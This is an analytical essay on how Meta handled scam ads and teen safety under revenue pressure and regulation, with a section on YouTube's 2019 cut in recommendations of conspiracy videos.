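The documents also show that Meta acted in one case because scams threatened its other income. In 2022, when it classed scam ads in general as a "low severity" problem, it told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams upset public figures and advertisers and so put engagement and revenue at risk. The revenue at risk (R) was evidently high enough for Meta to protect a famous brand, but it depended much less on a person who lost money to an unknown online shop.

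Rob Leathern, who worked on advertising integrity at Facebook until 2020, thinks this was shortsighted. He argues in Lazarus (2025), *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, that people who stop trusting ads respond less to all of them, which hurts every advertiser. This is Gowder's argument about self-control applied to fraud. The argument may prove right, but Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, so any such loss was not yet large enough to hold back growth.

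### The price of checking every advertiser's identity

In 2025, a customer needed only a user account to buy most ads on Facebook, and anyone could open one with a name, a birthdate, and an email address or phone number. A scammer whom Meta had banned could open another account. Advertiser verification makes this harder by requiring advertisers to pass an identity check before their ads run.

Meta's staff wrote that verifying advertisers was "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks", and estimated that the company could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks. Meta had already begun verifying political advertisers in 2018, after Russian advertisers posed as American activists during the 2016 election, and Leathern expected it to extend the checks to all advertisers.

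The main obstacle was cost. Staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to implement and could eventually reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, because Meta would block advertisers who did not verify. On 2024 revenue, 4.8% is $7.9 billion. The total for the first year could therefore reach $9.9 billion, about a seventh of Meta's 2024 operating income.

In 2024, 45% of Meta's revenue came from unverified sources, so in estimating a loss of 4.8% of total revenue, staff expected to keep roughly nine-tenths of that income. This seems plausible, since most legitimate businesses can produce identity documents. The $2 billion estimate is harder to interpret. A vendor that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, and at that price $2 billion would pay for at most 100 million checks. The estimate presumably included other costs or a very large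 number of new accounts. Meta said it turned the vendor down because its process took too long, regardless of price.

Verification also threatened a smaller source of income. Meta sells businesses a "verified" badge, bundled with customer support, for up to $349.99 a month, and managers feared that fewer businesses would buy it once everyone had to pass a check.

Staff also calculated that laws making Meta liable for its users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. If that loss had been nearly certain, avoiding it would have offset most of the cost of verifying advertisers. But in mid-2024 staff regarded a requirement to verify all advertisers worldwide as a "black swan", meaning an improbable catastrophe.

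Meta nevertheless came close to voluntarily announcing a goal of verifying all advertisers. Staff proposed the announcement in November 2024, which would let Meta set its own timetable and definition of verification and strengthen its position with lawmakers. They planned it for the first half of 2025, then postponed and later canceled it. A document records that leadership had changed its mind but gives no reason.

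### The China crackdown and its reversal

Meta's most informative experiment with enforcement involved advertisers in China. The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram but allows Chinese companies to advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these advertisers rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. Staff believed that about a quarter of all ads for scams and banned products on Meta's platforms came from China.

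Part of the problem was that Meta relied on 11 large Chinese agencies to sell the ads. These agencies received a commission of about 10% and often shared their accounts with smaller agencies that Meta knew little about. If software flagged an ad from one of the large agencies, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days. Staff noted that this was long enough for scammers to reach a huge audience.

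In 2024, Meta set up a team to deal with fraud from China. Over the second half of that year, the share of revenue from China that came from banned ads fell from 19% to 9%. Then, according to a document from late 2024, Meta asked the team to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, shelved other measures that had worked in tests and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025, banned ads' share of revenue from China had risen to about 16%.

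| Banned ads from China | Share of revenue from China | Annual value at 2024 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crackdown | 19% | $3.5 billion |
| End of 2024 | 9% | $1.7 billion |
| Mid-2025, after Meta disbanded the team | 16% | $2.9 billion |

There was no control group, so something other than enforcement might have caused either change. Scammers adapt, and fraud was rising across the internet. But other causes would have had to coincide with both the fall when the team started work and the rise after it stopped, which makes the episode better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. Lifting the freeze on agencies explains little of the rebound on its own. Lazarus reports that Meta readmitted 4,000 smaller agencies, which brought in $240 million a year. About half of that came from ads that broke Meta's rules, and this $120 million is less than 1% of Meta's revenue from China.

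Stone gave a different account on Meta's behalf. He said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Stone also said that the teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months. He said Meta gave up on bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world to concentrate on the most serious harms globally.

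A reasonable policy of concentrating on the worst harms worldwide could explain why Meta moved staff off a team devoted to one country, but not why it lifted the freeze, a step staff said would "unlock" revenue. Stone said Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024 because of misconduct by the new agencies. The policy also doesn't fit an exchange in May 2025, after staff found that 800 accounts had run $28 million of banned ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with the agencies' special protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, and another said it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that made up a tenth of the banned spending, but first wanted to check that colleagues responsible for ad growth would not object. Stone said that the figures were not final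 and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

The fall in user reports is also weaker evidence than it seems. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers who messaged users. Users who expect Meta to ignore their reports may stop reporting scams.

Meta set up a team for China even though no law required it to, and it accepted a significant loss for the few months the crackdown lasted. The ten-point drop amounted to about $1.8 billion a year in revenue from banned ads, but other advertisers would have replaced some of it.

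### Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan

Meta called its approach to verifying advertisers "reactive only", meaning it would oppose mandatory checks and introduce them for all advertisers only where lawmakers insisted. In three Asian markets, its response depended on what the authorities could do to it.

Japan had no verification law in 2024, but Meta feared that one was coming. Staff learned that Japanese officials judged the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. So they worked out which keywords and celebrity names people were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Staff described the aim as making such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. By the end, they had gone four days without finding a scam ad. A prominent legislator told the local press that fraudulent ads were decreasing,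 and Japan did not introduce a verification law.

Stone pointed out that deleting an ad from the library also removes it from Facebook and Instagram, so the cleanup did protect some users. But it also undermined the officials' test, because a keyword search can indicate how common scams are only if Meta treats the ads it turns up like any others. Once staff had cleaned up the results for the most popular searches, officials could learn little from them about the rest of the platform.

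Meta then built keyword lists for other countries and made the method part of a "general global playbook". Under the playbook, Meta would offer voluntary verification a year before an expected law and ask regulators for time to see how it worked. Six months later, it would require checks for new and risky advertisers. If a mandate came anyway, it would ask for an extension. Each step may reduce fraud a little, but the documents describe the sequence as a way to delay universal verification. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

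In 2025, Meta's staff helped Hong Kong's financial regulators draft a voluntary "anti-scam charter", which Meta and Google both signed. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the negotiations had removed language that would have forced Meta to verify financial advertisers, and that the final text contained no new commitments. The lobbyist may have exaggerated this success, as lobbyists have an incentive to do. The regulators said they had no power to require verification, which would also explain why the charter asked for nothing new.

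Taiwan's regulators had more power and used it. A 2023 law required platforms to verify financial advertisers. Meta asked for more time and got it, but still did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they told Meta to verify all advertisers and said it would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam ad.

Meta's staff estimated that 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules on deceptive ads or banned products. Fines on just 1,900 ads would cancel out that income, and fines on about 10,600 would exceed Meta's entire annual ad revenue there. Staff concluded that disobeying the law would cost more than leaving the market, and Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines. The threat of fines had a large effect even though Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations.

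Estimates of verification's effect vary widely. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in markets that required it. Taiwan's government reported that investment scam ads had fallen by 96% and ads impersonating someone by 94%. Meta's figure is the better guide to the effect of verification alone, because the government's figures cover particular types of scam and reflect several measures at once, including a system that scans Meta's ads and a portal for public reports.

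Even a 29% reduction overstates the worldwide benefit. Many scammers target several countries at once, and when Meta blocked them in Taiwan, its auction showed their ads more often elsewhere. Staff wrote that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would move too. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue abroad, which made compliance in Taiwan cheap. The shift also complicates comparisons between countries, because a law that pushes scams into neighboring countries looks more effective than it is when compared with them.

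In November 2025, Horwitz tested the difference between countries by placing ads through agencies that resold access to Chinese accounts. The ads asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week on their money, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's system blocked him from targeting Taiwan or Singapore, both of which require verification, but it ran the ads in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, where more than 20,000 people saw them. Meta's AI tools also suggested improvements to the pitch, such as the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

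Meta's verification requirements were narrower where the rules were narrower. Meta's *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India* (2025) applied to securities and investment ads, which India's securities regulator oversees. *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (Hyde-Carter, 2025) announced checks for advertisers that met Meta's risk criteria, partly to comply with local guidelines.

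### Google's voluntary verification

Google faced a similar choice and decided to extend verification beyond political advertisers. Like Meta, it began verifying political advertisers in 2018, and in 2020 it announced that it would verify other advertisers too (Canfield, *Increasing transparency through advertiser identity verification*, 2020). They would have to submit personal identification, business incorporation papers or similar documents, and users would be able to see an advertiser's name and country (Axios, *Google says all advertisers must prove identities moving forward*, 2020). By the end of 2024 the program covered more than 200 countries and territories, and verified advertisers accounted for over 90% of the ads users saw (PPC Land, *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*). In Australia the share was 98% in 2025 (Google, *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see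 them*).

It isn't clear what this cost Google. The best clue is the vendor's quote of at least $20 per advertiser, or $20 million per million advertisers, which is small for a company of Google's size. Google may have lost much more revenue from advertisers who failed the check or didn't bother with it, but it phased the checks in over several years, and outsiders can't separate that loss from the growth of the business. Verification may also have paid for itself by making ads more trustworthy. So Google's policy may not count as costly self-regulation. It does show that a very large advertising business can verify almost everyone and continue to prosper, which makes Meta's fears look less compelling, though Meta may have had more dishonest advertisers to lose.

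Google still had scam ads despite verification. In 2025 it removed more than 602 million ads for violations closely associated with scams and suspended over 4 million accounts for scam-related activity, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. Removal counts alone can't show which platform is doing worse, because a platform can remove more scam ads either by looking harder or by having more of them. Platformer nonetheless takes the gap between Google's removals in 2024 (415 million scam ads) and Meta's in most of 2025 (134 million) as a sign that Meta was doing worse. Stronger evidence comes from Meta's own staff, who studied online forums where fraudsters discuss their trade and concluded in April 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Consultants Meta had hired to study the Chinese market also found that Google required thorough identity checks,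 while would-be abusers saw Meta's enforcement as inconsistent.

Google's decision also put pressure on Meta, whose staff wrote in 2024 that Google's approach was "recalibrating industry and regulatory expectations". Once one large company shows that a safeguard is feasible, regulators can more easily demand it from others.

### The 2026 verification target and the European Commission's finding

In March 2026, a few months after the Reuters series, Meta (2026) announced that it would expand verification so that verified advertisers accounted for 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The checks would cover the highest-risk categories, and the remaining 10% of revenue would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop.

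This goes well beyond the few markets where the law required universal checks, and it might cost Meta a lot of money. But the company was under much more pressure than when it canceled its earlier plan. Two US senators had called for investigations, the US Virgin Islands had sued, and the European Commission had asked for information about scam ads. An increase in pF could therefore explain the change without any increase in V, the value leaders place on safety for its own sake.

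The target also leaves room for a good deal of fraud. Ten percent of Meta's 2025 revenue is about $20 billion, more than the $16 billion that staff had attributed to banned ads in 2024. The amount of fraud that gets through will depend largely on whether Meta can tell which businesses are low-risk, since scammers have every reason to pose as a low-risk business such as an ice cream shop.

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to properly assess the risk of scam ads or do enough to reduce it. Investigators found that millions of scam ads had drawn billions of views in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not sufficiently assessed common tactics, such as AI-generated images of public figures who appear to have profited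 from an investment. Its measures for detecting fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk were inadequate, as were its tools for users to report them. The Commission named advertiser verification as one way for Meta to find out who is behind its ads.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). It said it already used advertiser verification and had taken down 159 million scam ads in the last year, the same figure it gave in March for 2025. A count of removals does not show how many scams remained. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer group BEUC, welcomed the findings but said several other large platforms had the same problem.

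Meta can now reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it. The maximum fine, about $12 billion, happens to be close to the $11.6 billion that universal verification would cost in its first year, based on staff's estimated rates and 2025 revenue. The Commission has fined X, AliExpress and Temu under the same law (Kitson 2026, *European Commission says Meta still allows millions of fraudulent adverts on Facebook*), but its fines have all been far smaller.

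A much smaller fine might still be enough to get Meta to verify advertisers in the EU, because Meta would lose revenue only from ads shown there and could recover some of it by showing the same ads elsewhere. Unless Meta also verifies the riskiest advertisers worldwide, as it has promised, some of the scam ads blocked in the EU will probably reach people in countries with weaker rules.

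## Teenagers on Instagram: private accounts, hidden likes and the 2026 trials

When Meta blocks a scam ad, it immediately loses a measurable amount of revenue. Safeguards for teenagers mostly carry a longer-term risk of losing users who might otherwise stay for decades. Much of the evidence about how Meta weighed that risk comes from a brief filed by six school districts that sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), became public in November 2025.

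The districts' lawyers selected this evidence to persuade a judge to allow a trial, and they often quoted only a few words from a document. A Meta spokesman replied that the company had worked diligently to make its products safer, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025).

Researchers disagree about whether social media harms teenagers in general. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a working paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, cites several research groups that found little evidence of a link with mental health. But a company decides whether to adopt a safeguard based on what its own staff believe, and Meta's staff believed some harm was likely. In a 2019 internal survey, one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Zuckerberg agreed under oath that Meta knew "problematic use" was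 a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Meta defines problematic use as use that people often feel guilty about or unable to control, and that harms their sleep, relationships, parenting or productivity.

### Private accounts by default

Only approved followers can see the posts on a private Instagram account. Making teenagers' accounts private by default protects the many who never change their settings, and makes it harder for adult strangers to find and contact them.

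In 2020, Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended this change, according to Legal Reader. The growth team forecast that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result, and Meta put the change on hold. *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), by the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project, treats the forecast as the reason. Legal Reader is more cautious, and suggests that Meta may have worried that fewer "unwanted interactions" would mean less engagement. If so, Meta was counting some of the harm its staff wanted to prevent as engagement.

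The immediate loss of revenue would probably have been small. Meta's 2025 revenue was about $55 per daily user, so 1.5 million users would be worth about $83 million a year, or 0.04% of the total. If the losses accumulated for five years, they would reach about $410 million a year, or 0.2%. These figures are rough, because advertisers pay much more to reach people in some countries than in others. But given how small they are, Meta was probably mainly concerned about the longer term. Teenagers bring their friends and may remain customers as adults, and an internal document from 2024 called acquiring them "mission critical to the success of Instagram".

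In July 2021, Meta began making new accounts private by default, but only for users under 16. A British code requiring high-privacy settings for children was due to take full effect that September, so the law may have contributed. Meta extended the default to all teenagers in 2024, the year after a large group of American states sued it over harm to young users. No court had yet ordered the change, and if the growth team's forecast was right, Meta accepted a loss of users. However, the lawsuits had also raised the expected penalty for leaving the accounts public, so the change is weak evidence of costly self-regulation.

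### Hidden likes and other optional safeguards

Instagram's staff also wanted to make teenagers less anxious about how many likes their posts received. In a 2019 test called Project Daisy, they hid the number of likes on other people's posts but let users see the count on their own. Teenagers said this helped them and others. According to the plaintiffs' brief, Meta's researchers found that users became "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves".

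*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* reports that Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0% in the test, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points, and clicks on ads fell by 0.9%. The drop in revenue was nearly seven times the 0.15% ceiling that Meta later set for the team vetting advertisers, although that ceiling applied to the whole company's revenue. In a smaller test on Facebook in Australia, engagement fell, but the revenue estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

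The research team tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram in March 2020, but called the decision "a judgment call". It recommended dropping the project on Facebook, where likes worried older users much less. A later document listed blocking the Instagram launch as an option because Daisy had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue. Instagram released the feature in May 2021 as a setting that was off by default.

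Instagram said it was giving people a choice because some found hidden likes helpful and others found them annoying. This is reasonable, since users in the tests had complained that they could no longer tell which posts were popular. It explains why Instagram would let people turn the feature off, but not why the feature was off by default for everyone, including the teenagers it was meant to help.

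Defaults matter because few people change them. In 2021, staff developed "Take a Break", a reminder to stop after 20 minutes of continuous use, and wanted to test turning it on automatically for new teenage users. Managers refused to allow even the test. They considered the default a "one-way door", because withdrawing it later would look bad. The team also planned to disregard any version that caused "material ecosystem regressions", meaning a noticeable loss of growth, engagement or revenue.

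Meta launched Take a Break as an optional setting, after predicting that fewer than 1% of teenagers would use it. The adoption rate was 0.45%. Meta announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, which may well be true, but hardly anyone had set them. Quiet Mode, which limits notifications, followed in 2023, six years after staff first proposed something similar. It was adopted by 0.26% of Instagram users.

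These features resemble the weaker scam filter in the invented example from the first section. They cost Meta almost nothing and let it announce a new safeguard, but they couldn't help many people.

Stronger versions of these protections might have cost Meta less than it expected. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a 2023 Instagram presentation described problematic use as a reason that teenagers leave. Teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. This is a correlation, and unhappy teenagers may delete apps for other reasons, but it fits Gowder's argument that companies neglect long-term losses.

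### Seventeen strikes for sexual solicitation

Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that an account could incur 16 violations for "prostitution and sexual solicitation" before Instagram suspended it on the 17th. She called this a very high threshold by any industry standard.

The Tech Oversight Project describes the rule as a 17-strike policy for accounts "known to engage in trafficking". That goes further than her quoted words, since adults can solicit sex without trafficking anyone. But the policy is hard to defend even as she described it, because an account that solicits adults may also solicit children. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company now removes accounts as soon as they are flagged for sex trafficking, but did not say how long the old policy lasted.

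Meta may have allowed several strikes because software and human reviewers both make mistakes. If reviewers wrongly flagged one post in ten, and their mistakes were independent, an innocent account with three posts would have all three flagged only one time in a thousand. The other 14 strikes seem to have added little protection against such mistakes. These accounts can't have made up much of Instagram's audience, so neglect may explain the rule better than fear of losing revenue.

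Jayakumar also testified that Instagram offered no simple way to report child sexual abuse material, and that she had raised this several times after joining in 2020. Legal Reader notes that users could report spam and firearms sales fairly easily.

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later worked as a consultant for Instagram, had similarly told a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that teenagers had no adequate way to report unwanted sexual advances to Instagram. He said that in 2021 he had sent Zuckerberg and other executives survey evidence of bad experiences. Brian Boland, a former vice president, testified that Meta's leaders "don't meaningfully care about user safety". Boland's statement is an opinion about other people's motives, so it deserves less weight than Jayakumar's account of a specific rule in her own area.

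### Project Mercury

In late 2019, Meta's researchers designed an experiment called Project Mercury to find out how the company's apps affected people's lives. They planned to ask a randomly chosen group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to compare them with people who carried on as usual. With the survey company Nielsen, they would combine people's answers with records of their app and phone use. Because people would be assigned to stop at random, the experiment could measure cause and effect in a way that ordinary surveys can't.

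In a pilot study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. Meta then halted the project and didn't publish the result, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

Meta said that negative news coverage of the company had biased people's answers. Stone later said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", according to Fast Company. He also said the study confirmed what similar public studies had already found. Expectation effects are a real problem in such studies because researchers can't give anyone a placebo break from Facebook, so people who expect to feel better without it may report that they do.

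But the researchers understood from the start that participants would know whether they had stopped. Before the pilot, staff had described their design as "of much higher quality" than outside studies. Expectation effects are a good reason to treat the result cautiously, and perhaps to improve the study, but they don't explain why Meta kept the result from the public. The plaintiffs' brief quotes Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asking whether it was "really possible" to attribute the whole effect to media coverage. Another employee worried that if the findings leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco company hiding its research on cigarettes.

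The pilot provides little evidence about teenagers on Instagram because it covered Facebook users in general and lasted only a week. The Reuters report *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) originally referred to Instagram, but a correction removed those references.

The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked Facebook whether it could determine if greater use by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression, and asked the same about anxiety. The company answered "No" to both questions. Its answers left senators unaware of research they would surely have wanted to see. Read narrowly, the answers may still be defensible, since a one-week pilot among Facebook users could not establish whether there was a correlation.

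Meta was also selective about which survey results it published. In a 2018 survey of 20,000 American Facebook users, researchers classified 3.1% as having severe problematic use and 55% as having a mild form. Meta published the 3.1% as an upper bound. The next year, researchers revised the questions, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries and arrived at 12.5%, which Meta didn't publish. The revised questions may account for part of the difference, but 3.1% was no longer a safe upper bound.

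A company can have a financial reason to stop such research, because lawyers may obtain the results and use them to prove that it knew about a danger. EPIC, a digital rights group, notes that the states' case against Meta relied heavily on internal research. Penalties for ignoring known risks can therefore discourage companies from looking for risks, unless the law also requires them to investigate.

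### The verdicts and the settlement

For years Section 230 kept most lawsuits of this kind from reaching a jury. The plaintiffs got around it by arguing that features such as endless feeds and autoplay were defective regardless of what other users had posted. In March 2026, two juries found against Meta within two days of each other.

On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had endangered children and misled users about safety, and imposed a $375 million penalty (Leib, 2026, *Meta hit with $375 million verdict in New Mexico child safety case*). On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to change its platforms in the state, including better age checks, limits on how long minors can use them and restrictions on chatbots. The total of $942 million is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion (AP, 2026, *New Mexico attorney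 general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*). Meta said it would appeal.

On March 25, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Half was compensation and half punitive damages. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury made Meta responsible for 70%, or $4.2 million, which leaves $1.8 million for Google, YouTube's owner. The companies had argued that no scientific proof linked social media to mental illness and pointed to abuse in her home. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

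The award is tiny for companies of this size, but it came in a test case for about 2,000 others. If every plaintiff won the same amount, Meta would owe about $8.4 billion. Many will presumably lose or settle for less, and some are school districts, whose losses differ from a single user's. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, and Google said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

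The largest case, brought against Meta by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to federal trial in Oakland on August 18. The four states wanted product changes and up to $1.4 trillion in penalties, according to OPB's *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial about kids* (2026). AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* puts the amount at roughly $200 billion. On August 26, before Zuckerberg had testified, Meta settled with a coalition of 51 attorneys general. Florida refused to join and continued its own case, Orlando Weekly reports.

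Meta agreed to pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). That is at most $1.7 billion a year, or just under 1% of its 2025 revenue. The new limits on teenagers' use may eventually cost it more. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift, and the apps will shut them out between midnight and 6 a.m. An independent auditor with access to Meta's data and staff will check compliance, and most of the obligations will last ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

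The settlement also requires several safeguards that were previously optional or rejected, according to the terms in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes*. One concerns filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, and other executives supported a 2019 proposal to disable beauty filters, but Zuckerberg rejected it.

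| Safeguard for teenagers | When staff proposed it | What Meta did before the verdicts | Settlement terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private accounts | 2020 | Default for new under-16 accounts in 2021, for all teenagers in 2024 | Private by default |
| Hidden like counts | 2019 | Optional from May 2021 | Hidden by default |
| Reminders to take a break | 2021 | Optional from 2021 | Automatic after 15 minutes of continuous use |
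| Fewer notifications | 2017 | Optional Quiet Mode from 2023 | Muted in school hours by default |
| No cosmetic surgery filters | 2019 | Zuckerberg rejected a ban on beauty filters | Filters disabled |

Meta introduced the optional features before the states sued in late 2023, although the states had begun investigating after the 2021 leaks. It made all teenagers' accounts private after the states sued but before any verdict. It accepted hidden likes by default and the strict time limits only after losing in New Mexico and Los Angeles, while a much larger case was under way. This order fits the idea that Meta adopted cheap measures voluntarily and expensive ones under threat, though public anger was growing and other countries were passing new laws at the same time.

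Competition also made voluntary limits more expensive, because many teenagers could have moved to TikTok or YouTube if Instagram alone had cut them off after two hours. According to EPIC, Meta will pay about 30% of the settlement, or roughly $5 billion, only if those two companies adopt matching limits and make their own payments. This gives the states a reason to pursue Meta's rivals. Meta's willingness to pay more if the states succeed suggests that it considered losing teenagers to other apps a large part of the cost of limits.

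## YouTube's 2019 cut in recommendations of conspiracy and borderline videos

YouTube began recommending fewer conspiracy videos in January 2019 although no law or court required it to, whereas Meta accepted its strictest limits on teenagers' use only after losing in court. Outside researchers confirmed that YouTube's change had a real effect. This makes it a leading candidate for an example of costly self-regulation, though it is less clear that the change cost YouTube much.

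### The billion-hour goal and the proposals YouTube turned down

YouTube recommends videos on its homepage and in a list beside the video a person is watching. Its early system favored videos that drew many clicks, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 it began to favor watch time, or how long people watch a video. YouTube says that views immediately fell by 20% and that it accepted the drop to give viewers more value. Longer viewing also let YouTube show more ads.

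That year YouTube set a goal of increasing daily viewing about tenfold, to a billion hours, by the end of 2016. In *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories*, a Wired article reposted by VideoNuze, Thompson (2020) quotes Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, calling the goal "a religion". YouTube reached it in October 2016, when recommendations produced about 70% of watch time.

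The main evidence that YouTube rejected safety measures to protect this growth is an April 2019 Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. It draws on accounts from more than twenty current and recent employees, few of whom gave their names. One who did, Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016, had proposed that YouTube leave up videos that came "close to the line" of its rules but stop recommending them. The proposal reached YouTube's head of policy, and the company rejected it.

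In February 2018, a video claiming that victims of the Parkland school shooting were actors went viral on YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting the page's recommendations to vetted news sources, and managers refused. Bloomberg's source did not know why, but said YouTube was trying to increase news viewing at the time.

Bloomberg's reporting is weaker evidence than the Facebook documents, which include test results and executives' instructions. Its sources were mostly anonymous, and they were often inferring why managers had said no. A YouTube spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement first, and said that since 2017 its recommendations had used a measure of "responsibility" based partly on viewer surveys. Google's leaders also rejected at least one plan to reward engagement. In October 2017 Wojcicki proposed paying video makers according to how many people watched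 and for how long. Two people told Bloomberg that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused partly because the plan might push viewers further into their existing beliefs. A third said Google shelved the plan because it was too complicated.

### How the 2019 change worked

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules, and of videos that could "misinform users in harmful ways", such as those promoting a fake cure for a serious illness or claiming that the earth is flat. The company came to call both kinds borderline. It said that the change would affect less than 1% of the videos on the site.

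To find these videos, YouTube first had people rate tens of thousands of examples. The raters filled out a questionnaire, seen by Thompson, with about three dozen questions. They had to say, for instance, whether a video encouraged risky behavior, was intolerant of a group, was "inaccurate, misleading, or deceptive", or was satire. Up to nine people rated each video, and doctors rated the medical ones.

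Engineers then trained a classifier to predict the ratings from a video's title, description, comments and transcript, and from what people tended to watch before and after it. These viewing patterns helped the classifier distinguish a flat-earth video from a scientist's rebuttal that used the same words. The classifier scored each video on how likely it was to be borderline, and the recommendation system weighed this score along with many other signals.

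When raters disagreed about a contentious political video, YouTube often didn't count it as borderline, and the classifier learned not to flag similar videos. The method was therefore weakest on politically divisive falsehoods.

Demoted videos stayed online and still appeared in search results, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. Mark Sargent, who promotes the flat-earth theory and had about 89,000 followers, kept his channel, but it almost stopped attracting new viewers.

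### What YouTube gave up

In December 2019, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that the time Americans spent watching borderline videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70%. The company compared four weeks in September and October with January, when it began to recommend these videos less. The figure excludes viewing from subscriptions, searches and links on other sites, so total viewing of these videos must have fallen by less, unless viewing from those sources fell just as much.

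YouTube did not say how much the cut affected its total watch time, but its other statements allow a rough upper limit. It said in December 2019 that borderline videos made up "a fraction of 1%" of US viewing, and in 2021 that most of their views came from sources other than recommendations to non-subscribers. Suppose such recommendations of borderline videos still supplied 0.5% of all watch time after the cut. Before a 70% fall they would have supplied about 1.7%, so YouTube would have lost 1.2% of its watch time. Bloomberg put YouTube's sales at more than $16 billion a year, and 1.2% of that is about $190 million.

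The real loss was probably far smaller, because someone who isn't offered a flat-earth video will usually watch something else. In 2021 YouTube said that many advertisers refused to appear beside borderline videos, so each view of one was a missed chance to earn money. It added that an earlier demotion of "salacious or tabloid-type" videos had increased watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. This shows that recommending less of something popular need not reduce total viewing, though demoting conspiracy videos in 2019 may have had a different effect.

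Rating the videos was cheap for a company of YouTube's size. If nine people had rated each of 50,000 videos, spending 20 minutes apiece, the work would have taken 150,000 hours and cost about $3 million at $20 an hour.

### What outside audits found

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) independently tested YouTube's claims in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and collected the first 20 recommendations beside it. They kept the 1,000 most recommended videos each day and analyzed more than 8 million recommendations in total. They used their own classifier to estimate which videos promoted conspiracy theories. About 78% of the videos it flagged did promote them, and it detected 86% of all the videos that did.

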